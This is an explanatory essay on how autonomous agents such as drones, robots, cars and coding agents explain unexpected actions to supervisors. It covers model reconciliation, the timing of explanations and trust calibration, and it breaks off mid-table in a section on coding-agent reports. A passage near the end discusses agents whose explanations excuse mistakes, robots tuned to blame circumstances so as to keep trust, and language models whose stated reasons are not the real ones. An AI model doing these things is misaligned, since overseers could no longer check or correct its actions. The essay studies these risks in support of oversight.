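The firefighting drone can fly its passengers straight to safety, which takes 10 minutes, or put out the fire first, which makes the trip 16 minutes. Suppose the drone's model assigns a penalty of 1 for each minute, 50 for breaking the ban on fighting fires with passengers on board, and 100 for leaving people who urgently need evacuation trapped. (These figures are invented.) Flying straight to safety has a total penalty of 10 + 100 = 110, and putting out the fire first has a total of 16 + 50 = 66, so the drone puts out the fire first.

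The next table shows how the same choice looks to supervisors with different gaps in their knowledge. The supervisor who is unaware of the priority knows that drones should clear blocked exits, but thinks the penalty for leaving the evacuees trapped is only 20.

| What the supervisor lacks | Cost of flying on | Cost of turning | Smallest sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 66 | None |
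| The fact | 10 | 66 | A fire is blocking an urgent evacuation |
| The rule | 10 | 66 | Drones clear exits for urgent evacuations, even with passengers on board |
| The priority | 30 | 66 | Freeing an urgent evacuation matters more than the ban and a six-minute delay combined |
| The fact and the rule | 10 | 66 | Both |

If the only thing the supervisor doesn't know is that the exit is blocked, one sentence saying so is enough, because the blockage makes the cost of flying on 110 instead of 10.

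A supervisor who lacks both the fact and the rule needs to be told both. Correcting only one leaves the cost of continuing the flight at 10, so a drone that tested the corrections one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The supervisor who does not know the priority does not need its exact figure. Turning is the better choice whenever leaving the evacuation trapped costs more than 56, so the supervisor only needs to know that freeing it matters more than the ban (50) and the six extra minutes (6) combined. But with only that knowledge, the supervisor could not predict what the drone would do if the delay were longer. With these costs, it would fly on if fighting the fire added more than 50 minutes to the trip.

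Gervasio and colleagues make a similar distinction for changes of plan. "Diverting to rescue newly detected group" is enough explanation if a drone's supervisor did not know about the group. If the drone changes the order of two rescues the supervisor already knows about, it also has to give a reason, such as a fire that is growing faster than expected.

The message for the firefighting drone also mentions the usual ban. The formal definition doesn't require this for someone who already knows about the ban, but it may still help. It shows that the drone has taken the ban into account, which a supervisor who suspects a fault may well doubt.

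### Every difference, the plan's own actions, or the minimal set

Chakraborti and colleagues compare minimal explanations with two kinds that are easier to compute. One lists every difference between the two models, and the other lists only the differences that concern the actions in the agent's plan.

Suppose the supervisor lacks both the fact and the rule. They also think that putting out the fire takes eight minutes, when it takes four, and that a closed charging station is open. Before any explanation, they believe that flying on costs 10 and turning costs 70.

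| Explanation | What the drone tells the supervisor | Cost of flying on afterward | Cost of turning afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference | The blocked exit, the rule, the four minutes and the closed charging station | 110 | 66 |
| Only the plan's own actions | The four minutes | 10 | 66 |
| Minimal complete set | The blocked exit and the rule | 110 | 70 |

The explanation that covers only the actions in the drone's plan fails because the supervisor's main mistake is about the alternative. The supervisor already knows that the drone can turn and put out the fire, but doesn't know why flying on would be worse. This kind of explanation is more useful when an observer thinks the agent's plan is impossible.

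Listing every difference always gives a complete explanation, but the list can be very long. A drone's map and its supervisor's could easily differ in hundreds of details unrelated to the fire.

The minimal set leaves some mistakes uncorrected, and these can cause trouble later. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The person sees no need to tuck in the arm, so the minimal explanation is that the robot must do this before it moves.

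*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how this explanation can later fail. If the person learns that the robot must also crouch before it moves, but doesn't know that tucking in its arm makes it crouch, they will think the plan is missing a step. The robot could have prevented this by explaining both facts at the start. That longer explanation still holds whatever else the person learns about the robot, so it suits someone who will work with the same agent for months. The minimal explanation is better for a supervisor who has seconds to decide.

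### How people explain plans and judge explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method a year after proposing it, using a mock search-and-rescue mission in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). A robot plans routes inside a damaged building, where rubble has blocked some paths and new ones have opened. The commander outside has only a map from before the disaster.

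In one study, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 plans each. They saw the true map and the commander's map, and marked on the commander's map whatever they thought the commander needed to know. Twelve of the students had to show that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had the same task but also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal complete sets.

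People can therefore find minimal explanations when asked to be brief, but they may not choose them otherwise. The maps had few differences and the students had no time limit, so marking everything was easy.

Students were more confident that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the plan with a particular alternative or worked out the cost of each.

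The researchers also noticed that explanations can be shorter after the event. If the robot has already driven through a corridor that the commander thought was blocked, the commander can work out that it is clear. Similarly, a supervisor who has watched the drone put out the fire, and then seen another drone fly out past it, needs less explanation, though in both cases it is too late to object.

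In the other study, 27 people played the commander in a game. They saw the robot's route on their outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best route or just one that worked. Players earned 50 points for a correct answer, usually lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for an explanation. Depending on the case, the robot explained every difference between its map and theirs, only the differences that affected its own route, or the minimal set.

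Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. On a few maps, the differences that affected the route were enough to show that it worked, but not that it was the best. People generally recognized this, so they seem to have noticed when an explanation was incomplete.

These results cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they do not show how much the explanation helped. The commanders also lacked only facts about a map. Rules and priorities are harder to draw, and the study did not test whether people would understand them as quickly.

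### Relevant circumstances

In a survey about a kitchen robot, Wang and colleagues asked 33 participants what they wanted to hear in an explanation. The participants also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The key contextual factors and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
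| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The general goal | 1.59 |
| The action | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher scenario, the key factors are that the door is closed and the robot cannot open it while holding the cups. This explanation combines a fact with a rule, like the one for the supervisor who knew neither.

Model reconciliation would predict the low ratings for the action and the goal. The user could see the robot drive to the dishwasher and had given it the goal of loading the cups, so neither explanation would correct anything. An observer who does not know the goal might give different ratings. For example, the most useful thing the drone could tell its supervisor may be its goal, "I am clearing an exit for an urgent evacuation."

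The ratings are weaker evidence against extra detail. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the average rating by only 0.32, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. Participants also read at their own pace, so a few extra words were little burden.

### Why this action instead of another

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on that alternative. Suppose a drone puts out a fire with passengers aboard. If a supervisor asks why it did not take the passengers to safety first, the answer has to mention the urgent evacuation. If the supervisor asks why an empty drone was not used instead, the answer could be that the nearest one is 15 minutes away.

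A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason for an action instead of a particular alternative. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a complete explanation covers every alternative at once, because it leaves the person unable to think of a better plan. If the person names some alternatives, the agent only has to show that its plan is at least as good as each of them:

C(π, H + E) ≤ C(π′, H + E) for every alternative π′ that the person named

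The shortest explanation that does this is never longer than the minimal complete one, but the person may then think of another alternative and ask again.

A named alternative also helps people who have all the relevant information but cannot see why the plan is best. The formal method assumes that people can plan as well as the agent, which is unrealistic for someone who supervises 20 drones. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest working through the person's alternative alongside the agent's plan. The agent can also simplify the problem or give an example of a worse plan.

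In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) developed a program that explains why an agent took one action rather than another, for agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The program starts with the full explanation and removes the parts that are irrelevant to the choice between the two actions.

In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is not in her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation needs only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff tested the program on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. As full explanations grew beyond about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly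 constant in length.

### An experiment in which explanations did not clearly help

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people. The analysis covers 104 participants, who read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario.

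Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. But contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. In two of the pancake scenarios, they also made people more confident that the robot had done what it should.

A contrastive explanation can fail by addressing the wrong alternative. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, a drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but moved toward a charging station. The full explanation included the drone's low battery. The contrastive one gave only the reason it was moving instead of charging, that it had not yet reached the station. Most people would probably wonder why it was not guiding the rescuer. Winikoff suspects a similar mismatch in one of the pancake scenarios and recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

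Compared with no explanation, neither kind of explanation significantly increased people's trust in the system or their confidence that it had acted correctly. In two scenarios, including the low-battery one, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

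A simpler reason may be that the scenarios were fairly routine and the descriptions often gave away in advance why the agent acted as it did. For example, participants learned that the pancake robot had no mixer before they read that it mixed the ingredients by hand. They had little to correct, so they needed no explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence against explaining ordinary actions at length, but much weaker evidence about actions that look like faults.

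### Comparing rules

A priority ranks one rule above another, so it is hard to explain without mentioning an alternative. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) gives the example of a shopping robot whose user wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. It has a rule to bring back everything the user wants and a more important rule against stealing, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

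If the user asks why the robot did not bring everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the user asks more questions, the robot describes how it would have taken both items while paying for only one, and says that stealing the glasses would be worse than leaving the watch behind.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people written conversations with the robot. In some, the robot named the rules and alternatives in plain English. In others, it gave only a vague answer, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules". In a third version, it used awkward sentences translated directly from its logical formulas. People who read the plain-English version agreed more strongly than people who read either of the others that they understood how the robot made decisions.

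This suggests that an agent should name the rules it is comparing, not just say that something was more important. However, the detailed conversations were also longer than the vague ones, and the study measured only whether people felt that they understood. That feeling can be misleading, as it was for the pilots who were unaware of gaps in their own knowledge.

The robot's rules also differ from the costs in the drone example. Kasenberg and colleagues allow some rules to be absolute, so that no number of unbought watches could justify one theft. With costs, a long enough delay for the passengers can outweigh the urgent evacuation. To predict what the agent will do next time, an observer needs to know whether its priorities are absolute or can be outweighed.

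### Acting as the observer expects

An agent can sometimes avoid the need to explain by doing what the observer expects. An *explicable plan* is one whose cost in the observer's model, C(π, H), is close to the minimum possible in that model, C\*(H), even if another plan has a lower cost in the agent's own model.

In the 2018 search-and-rescue game, such plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans. The robot also used compromise plans, which had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction on average, while its best plans needed 2.5 corrections. These averages come from different mixtures of maps, so they give only a rough idea of the extra cost.

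Even when the robot followed an explicable plan, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues think this was partly because the game rewarded caution and partly because people are not perfect planners. Someone may not realize that a route is the best one on their own map.

The extra cost can be especially high in an unusual situation, because the situation may have made the usual action wrong. In the drone example, the supervisor expects the drone to fly on, which would cost 110 instead of 66 and leave the people in the other evacuation trapped. The expected plan may even be impossible, for example if it goes through a corridor full of rubble.

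An agent that always acts as expected also gives people no chance to learn how it handles rare situations, so they would be just as confused when it had to act differently.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019) recommends combining the two approaches when the expected plan is too costly or communication is difficult. For example, the drone might drop off its passengers at a nearby landing site before fighting the fire. Suppose the whole plan takes 18 minutes, and delaying the urgent evacuation is half as bad as leaving it trapped, which adds 50. The plan would then cost 18 + 50 = 68 in the drone's model, only 2 more than its best plan.

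This compromise would be much easier to explain to a supervisor who knows neither the fact nor the priority, and who assigns a penalty of 20 to leaving the evacuation trapped. Once they know about the blocked exit, they will assign a penalty of 30 to flying on, 66 to turning at once, and 18 + 10 = 28 to setting the passengers down first. The compromise will look best to them, so the drone can leave out the priority. A small extra penalty like this may be justified when the supervisor has time to read only one short sentence.

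### When neither approach works

Some agents cannot easily give their reasons. Model reconciliation works most naturally when the agent has a list of facts, rules and costs to compare with the person's, and many agents learn by trial and error without producing one. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, considers model reconciliation relevant to these agents too, but notes that researchers have done very little to adapt it. If acting as people expect would also make such an agent too much worse at its task, its actions will confuse them.

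An explanation also fails to settle the matter if the supervisor understands the drone's reason but rejects its priorities. H describes what a person believes about the agent, which may differ from what they want the agent to do. A supervisor could accept that turning toward the fire is the best plan by the drone's priorities and still think that drones should never take passengers near a fire. If they believe the penalty for breaking the ban should be 200, they will put the cost of turning at 216 and of flying on at 110. Repeating that the exit is blocked will not change their mind. If the drone gives way and flies on, the people in the other evacuation stay trapped, which the drone's designers considered worse.

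A supervisor with authority over the fleet then has to decide which priority is right. The explanation still helps, because it identifies exactly what the supervisor disagrees with and would need to overrule. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could negotiate with the agent and change its model, but their method only changes the person's model to match the agent's. Kasenberg and colleagues likewise leave it to later work to have agents revise the importance of their rules after talking to people.

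Correcting only the person's model is risky when the agent is wrong. Suppose smoke from somewhere else has misled the drone's sensors and the exit is clear. A message that a fire is blocking the exit would still make the turn look right, and would count as a complete explanation by the formal definition. If the message names the exit, the supervisor can at least check a camera or ask the crew there, which they couldn't do if it mentioned only a "higher-priority task".

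## When to explain, and what explanations do to understanding and trust

A drone can choose the right fact to tell its supervisor but send it at the wrong time. If the message about the blocked exit arrives after the supervisor has recalled the drone, the other evacuation has already lost time. If it arrives while the supervisor is guiding another drone through a difficult landing, the distraction may do more harm than the misunderstanding would have.

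### Before, during or after the action

| When the agent explains | What the observer can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | Object, or find another way to do the job | An interruption, even if the observer would never have noticed the action |
| While acting | Make sense of what they see, and stop the agent if something looks wrong | Attention they may need for watching the action |
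| After acting | Learn the rule for next time, or ask for a change to it | Little attention if the message waits for a quiet moment, but the observer may already have intervened by mistake |

An explanation given before an action lets the observer veto it only if there is enough time to respond. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a brief cue indicated which color of coin to collect. Players took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the cue, close to the three seconds predicted by a model of attention. A supervisor who has to read a sentence, look at a map and decide whether to overrule a drone will need much longer.

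Explaining first can also backfire. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (Stange and Kopp, 2021), participants found a social robot's undesirable action less desirable when the robot explained it in advance than when it explained it afterward, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Participants who heard the explanation first felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control and trusted the robot less. This may be because a robot that announces something unwelcome and then does it anyway seems to give people no say. If so, an advance explanation should come with a real chance to object.

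### A rule for interrupting

An agent should explain an action without being asked if

p × C > I

where p is the chance that the observer will otherwise misunderstand the action, C is the cost of that misunderstanding and I is the cost of interrupting. The rule assumes that the explanation will work. If it would clear up the misunderstanding only half the time, the left side should be half as large.

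The invented penalties from the planning example illustrate this, with one point equal to a minute's delay. If the supervisor recalls the firefighting drone, the total penalty is 110 instead of 66, so C is 44. If there is a 50% chance that an uninformed supervisor would do this, silence adds an expected 0.5 × 44 = 22 points. If reading the message adds only 1 point, the drone should send it.

Suppose a drone swerves around a falling tree that the supervisor can see. The supervisor has a 2% chance of mistaking the swerve for a fault, which would lead to a needless five-minute inspection. Staying silent would therefore waste an average of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 minutes, so the drone should not explain the swerve.

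The rule also gives a break-even probability of confusion, I / C, above which the agent should explain. It is 1/44, or about 2.3%, for the firefighting drone, so the drone should explain even if confusion is unlikely. It is 20% for the swerve. A single cutoff for surprise, like those described earlier, would therefore be too strict for some actions and too lax for others.

Sometimes it is best to wait before explaining. If the supervisor is in the middle of that difficult landing, interrupting might lose 30 points, more than the 22 lost by staying silent. But if the landing will be over in 20 seconds, and there is only a 10% chance that the supervisor recalls the drone before then, waiting loses about 0.1 × 44 + 1 = 5.4 points, much less than either alternative.

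The chance of a misunderstanding depends partly on what the observer has noticed. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that slows for a pedestrian. If the driver has already seen the pedestrian, an explanation is redundant and may distract. If the driver hasn't, the explanation could be critical for safety. The paper proposes tracking the driver's gaze to tell the two cases apart.

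### Selective explanations in an automated car

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that announced every event immediately with one that sometimes waited or stayed silent. In virtual reality, 41 people rode in the passenger seat while they watched the road, used a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video. The researchers had decided in advance how the selective car would handle each event. Participants rated each event from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings, first for the car that always spoke and then for the selective car.

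| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriateness | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.7, 4.5 | 3.7, 1.5 | 4.7, 2.4 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.4, 4.6 | 3.9, 1.6 | 3.9, 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.1, 6.1 | 1.9, 2.5 | 5.9, 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone with breaks | Waited 20 seconds | 4.2, 5.2 | 4.0, 2.6 | 4.0, 4.2 |
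| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited 20 seconds | 4.1, 5.0 | 4.3, 2.5 | 5.1, 4.8 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.7, 5.2 | 4.4, 2.2 | 3.6, 2.4 |

In both cases, participants found the delayed message more appropriate, less disruptive, and not significantly less useful. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely."

The results for silence were more mixed. Participants did not find it significantly more appropriate than announcing the pedestrian, and they rated the announcement as much more useful. By Rakotonirainy and colleagues' reasoning, the announcement should have been redundant, because passengers watching the road could already see the pedestrian. But some wanted to hear that the car had detected the pedestrian too. An observer may understand what the agent should do without knowing whether it has detected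 the problem, so an agent that considers only which facts about the situation the observer is missing will underestimate the value of speaking.

For the emergency vehicle, both cars gave the same message at the same moment, but participants rated it slightly more disruptive from the selective car. Differences of about half a point may therefore mean little, although most of the differences in interruption were much larger.

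Average trust was almost identical for the two cars (4.95 and 4.96), but the more people trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective car compared with the talkative one (a correlation of 0.79). Passengers who start with less trust may need more explanations at first. The participants were all between 19 and 30, and most had never been in an automated vehicle.

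### The cost of too many explanations

An explanation can interrupt what someone is doing, so its timing matters. Hamid and colleagues cite research showing that people interrupted in the middle of a task take longer, make more errors and feel more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted between tasks. Rakotonirainy and colleagues say that drivers gradually stop needing explanations for behavior they have seen repeatedly, so a system that doesn't account for their experience will burden them with explanations they no longer need.

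People may also stop paying attention if an agent sends needless messages. Suppose one needless message makes the supervisor 5 percentage points less likely to read the next important one. If reading the important message would save 22 points, the reduced attention loses an average of 0.05 × 22 = 1.1 points, more than the 1 point lost directly by sending the needless message. An agent should count both losses when it decides whether to send a message.

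How quickly this happens with explanations is unclear. The sessions in Hamid and colleagues' study lasted about an hour, but a supervisor might work with the same fleet for years.

### Robots that warn of problems and robots that report them

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a container. In each video, the robot couldn't do this because the bin of screws was empty, a person moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the container was too far away.

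Each participant watched three videos, each with a different problem and a different kind of message. Two of the messages came after the robot had failed. One said only that the robot could not complete its task, and the other named the step that had failed, for example that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. For the third message, a warning, the robot monitored the conditions its task depended on. When one no longer held, it named the problem and said what it would be unable to do.

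| Message | Correct cause, bin empty | Correct cause, bin moved | Correct cause, container too far | Trust (1–7) | Explained at an appropriate time (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 24% | 59% | 33% | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Failure and failed step | 38% | 57% | 39% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Warning with the cause | 63% | 73% | 81% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The warning did best on every measure, and 127 participants preferred it. But it came earlier than the other messages and, unlike them, gave the cause. Participants probably diagnosed the problem better because they were told the cause, since a robot that named the empty bin afterward would have given them the same information. The experiment cannot show how much the earlier timing added.

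A vague reason also misled people. When the bin was empty, the robot reported that it could not detect a screw, which was true but could mean either that there were no screws or that the robot had missed them. Given this reason, 52% of participants wrongly concluded that it had missed screws, compared with only 5% when the robot gave no reason.

These were all real failures to complete the task, so the results apply only indirectly to a drone that is doing the right thing. Still, they suggest that the drone should name the blocked exit instead of reporting that it "cannot continue on the planned route."

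### Explaining ordinary actions in advance

Zhu and Williams (2020) studied a robot that announced its actions before it took them. *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020) describes the experiment in detail. Participants solved math problems to move across a game board and needed colored resources to clear squares. A robot behind them collected one color at a time, and they had to turn around to see which. In one round the robot said nothing, in another it announced the next color, and in a third it also said that the participant was running low on that color.

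The analysis covers 21 people who each played all three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average trust was 7.1 at the start, 6.7 after the silent round, 7.5 after the round with announcements and 7.8 after the round with reasons. There was fairly strong evidence that trust was higher after either kind of message than after silence, but no clear difference between the two kinds. Some participants found the reasons wordy.

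Part of the gain may come from the questionnaire. Three of its 14 questions asked how often the robot would provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people, so a silent robot was bound to score badly on them. These three questions could account for the whole gap between a silent robot and one that gave reasons if the score on each rose by about 5.4 points. That would be a large rise, so they probably explain only part of the gap.

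Zhu also used video of 17 participants to measure how long they spent watching the robot. They watched for 4.2% of the silent round, 3.3% of the round with announcements and 2.5% of the round with reasons. The overall test was inconclusive, although a direct comparison of silence with reasons favored a real difference. Designers usually hope people will watch a robot less so that they can do their own work, but less watching is a benefit only if the robot rarely makes mistakes.

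Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured attention differently in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across three maps in turn. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them also heard that the robot was "programmed to avoid the comets."

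On the first two maps, people who had heard this explanation played Snake more actively and lost less often, which suggests that they felt able to watch the robot less. This advantage was gone by the third map. The direct comparisons on each map were not statistically significant, so the pattern is tentative. An explanation would plausibly help most when the robot is new, since people could soon learn the same thing by watching. Rare situations would give them far fewer chances to learn by watching, so an explanation of one could stay useful for longer, though the experiment did not test this.

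The explanation had no significant overall effect on trust ratings, but knowing the rule apparently made breaking it look more like a malfunction. When the robot entered a forbidden square, participants who had heard the explanation rated it significantly higher for malfunction than participants did when it made no error. Without the explanation, ratings after an error fell in between.

A supervisor who learns that drones with passengers never fight fires will understand routine missions better, but may be even quicker to suspect a fault when one of these drones turns toward a fire. Training for drone supervisors therefore needs to cover the exception as well.

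### Surprising and undesirable behavior

In *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020), Stange and Kopp compared three ways for a social robot to explain its behavior, which was sometimes surprising or undesirable. The robot stated what it was doing, gave a reason, or did both. All three made its behavior easier to understand and more desirable to observers. Stating the action alone worked about as well as giving the reason alone, and doing both worked best.

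Zhu likewise found no clear difference between only announcing an action and also explaining it. Both results are more favorable to a bare statement than the kitchen-robot survey's were. A bare statement probably helps when people cannot tell what the robot is doing, such as when it is behind them.

Explanations can make a robot's undesirable behavior more acceptable, which is useful when the robot has a good reason for it but could hide a mistake when it doesn't.

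### Four effects that are easy to confuse

An explanation can make people feel informed without helping them predict what the agent will do. It can also increase their trust in the agent without helping them notice when it is wrong. Studies therefore need to measure felt understanding, prediction, trust and error detection separately.

| Effect | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
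| Feeling informed | Ask people whether the explanation helped | Usually improves |
| Predicting the next action | Ask what the agent will do in a new case, then compare | Rarely tested |
| Trust | Ask for ratings, or record how closely people watch | Improves in some studies only |
| Trusting only when the agent is right | Compare how often people follow correct and incorrect advice | Often poor |

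People can think they understand a failure when they do not. In LeMasurier and colleagues' experiment, participants who heard no reason for the failure were fairly confident about its cause, averaging 5.2 out of 7, although most were wrong about the empty bin and the distant container.

Naming the cause of a past failure is also easier than predicting a future action. None of the experiments on warnings and announcements measured how well people could predict what the robot would do in a new situation, which is the best test of whether an explanation has corrected their mental model.

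In a survey of 30 people reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 27 believed they would trust an automated vehicle much more if it could explain its actions. Newer experiments only partly support this expectation. Explanations did not significantly increase trust in the mostly routine scenarios that Winikoff tested. Hamid and colleagues' selective car explained less often without losing trust, although it still gave explanations when they mattered most. Neither result contradicts the gains that Zhu and LeMasurier and colleagues found.

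Ratings of trust can also differ from what people do. Rosenthal and Carter found possible changes in attention that did not appear in the ratings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated a consistently wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and realized that it often made mistakes. It still persuaded them 61% of the time on the final trial, significantly more than chance.

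High trust is not a good result in itself. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot. When the two don't match, people trust the robot too much or too little.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured this mismatch by recording how often people switched from their own answer to an AI system's suggestion. Ideally, they would switch often when they were wrong and the system was right, and rarely when the system was wrong. With one type of explanation, one group switched in 76.7% of the cases where they should have and 73.3% of the cases where they should not have, so the explanation barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Text explanations worked better for people with experience of AI, who switched less often but more selectively, in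 51.1% of the cases where they should have and 36.9% of the cases where they should not have.

### When an explanation excuses a mistake

These results lead to the main objection to explaining unusual actions, which is that an observer who cannot check what the agent reports may accept a mistake as a justified exception. The risk is especially high with unusual actions because the observer has no experience of what a correct one looks like.

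Suppose that fires block an urgent evacuation in 1 mission out of 500, and that smoke makes a drone wrongly detect such a fire in 1 mission out of 2,000. The drone sends the same message in both cases, and four out of five of these messages are true. Better wording cannot raise that proportion, because the drone would use the same words when it is mistaken. A supervisor who does not know about the smoke problem may believe every message.

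People seem inclined to accept such statements. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes a family healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to trust the robot than the person, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. Believing a robot's records over someone's memory is not always wrong, but more transparency did not make participants more cautious. The researchers suggest that people accept a machine's answer because it is easier.

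Blaming circumstances can also protect a robot's reputation. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared a delivery robot's responses after a failure. A long explanation, which covered the mistake and the steps to fix it, was the most likely to restore lost trust, but denying responsibility and blaming something else was the best way to keep trust high. The researchers point out that a truthful denial need not be unethical. However, a designer who adjusted a robot's messages only to maximize trust could end up with a robot that makes excuses. The problem is worse if the stated reason is not the real one, as can happen with language models.

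### Checkable facts, admitted exceptions and overrides

One reply to the objection is that the agent should cite a fact the observer can check. In the smoke example, if there is a four in five chance that the exit is blocked, flying on has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90, compared with 66 for turning toward the fire, so the supervisor should let the drone turn.

Now suppose the message names the exit and there is a camera nearby. The camera shows a fire in 95% of cases where the exit is blocked. Smoke also makes it appear to show one in 10% of cases where the exit is clear.

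| What the supervisor has | Chance that the exit is blocked | Expected penalty for flying on | Penalty for turning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 80% | 90 | 66 | Turn |
| The message, and a camera that shows a fire | 97% | 107 | 66 | Turn |
| The message, and a camera that shows no fire | 18% | 28 | 66 | Fly on |

The check is valuable because it can change the decision.

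There is some evidence that people notice wrong explanations when they can compare them with what they see. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 people in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. These errors lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical. This eases the worry that people accept explanations blindly, but it also means that a bad explanation can make them doubt good driving. The study does not show whether they would have noticed a bad driving decision.

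Another reply is that the agent should say when it is departing from its usual behavior. A drone that says "I do not normally fight fires with passengers on board" alerts the supervisor that the decision deserves a closer look. Rosenthal and Carter's result indirectly supports this, since people who knew the rule were more likely to see a breach as a malfunction. But their robot never gave a reason for breaking the rule. A good reason might remove the suspicion as well as the confusion, and Stange and Kopp's results suggest that stating an action together with its reason is particularly good at making behavior look justified.

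The observer also needs a way to overrule the agent. Krause and Vossen (2020) note in *When to explain* that an explanation can help someone who disagrees with the agent's plan make an informed choice to disregard it. Rakotonirainy and colleagues likewise want drivers to be able to endorse or override the car's actions. Neither paper tests whether people would override the right decisions.

Agents could ask for confirmation only when there is reason to doubt them. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) recommends that after repeated errors, a robot start checking its work or asking a person to confirm its decisions. In that study, expressive sounds and faces after a failure made people feel better about the interaction, but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Whether the robot succeeded or failed at the task had a much larger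 effect. Similarly, a drone that turns toward a fire could ask for approval when its sensors disagree or when similar decisions have recently been wrong, and otherwise announce the turn and leave the supervisor time to stop it.

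## Language-model agents that do something their users did not expect

Many people now supervise language models that work through tools. A user might ask one to fix a bug, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it considers the job done. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another program. The software around the model, called the *harness*, carries this out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

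After thirty steps, the agent may have read a dozen files and several error messages that the user has not read, and the user often sees only a short summary. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, users typically see their own messages, the model's replies and sometimes messages to and from tools. They may not know the app developer's instructions to the model, and they don't see the model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, except perhaps as a summary.

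Sometimes the user remembers something the agent has lost. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. An agent that breaks an agreement made two hours earlier may no longer have the message that contained the agreement.

A supervisor watching a drone can see it turn whether or not it sends a message, but a user who reads only an agent's summary depends on that summary to learn what the agent did. If the summary leaves out an unexpected action, the user may not notice it until something breaks.

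### A failing test that contradicts the specification

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether the code gives the expected result. The test passes only if the code refuses returns on the 30th day after a purchase, but the code accepts them. The usual response is to change the code until the test passes.

This time, the agent finds a specification in the project's documents that allows returns up to and including day 30, so the code is correct and the test is wrong. The agent leaves the code alone and reports, "I made no changes. The test still fails." The report is accurate, but the developer has not read the specification and will probably conclude that the agent couldn't find the bug.

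A better report would have four parts.

| Part | What the agent could write | What the developer might otherwise think |
|---|---|---|
| The norm | "I would normally change the code to make this test pass." | The agent misunderstood the request |
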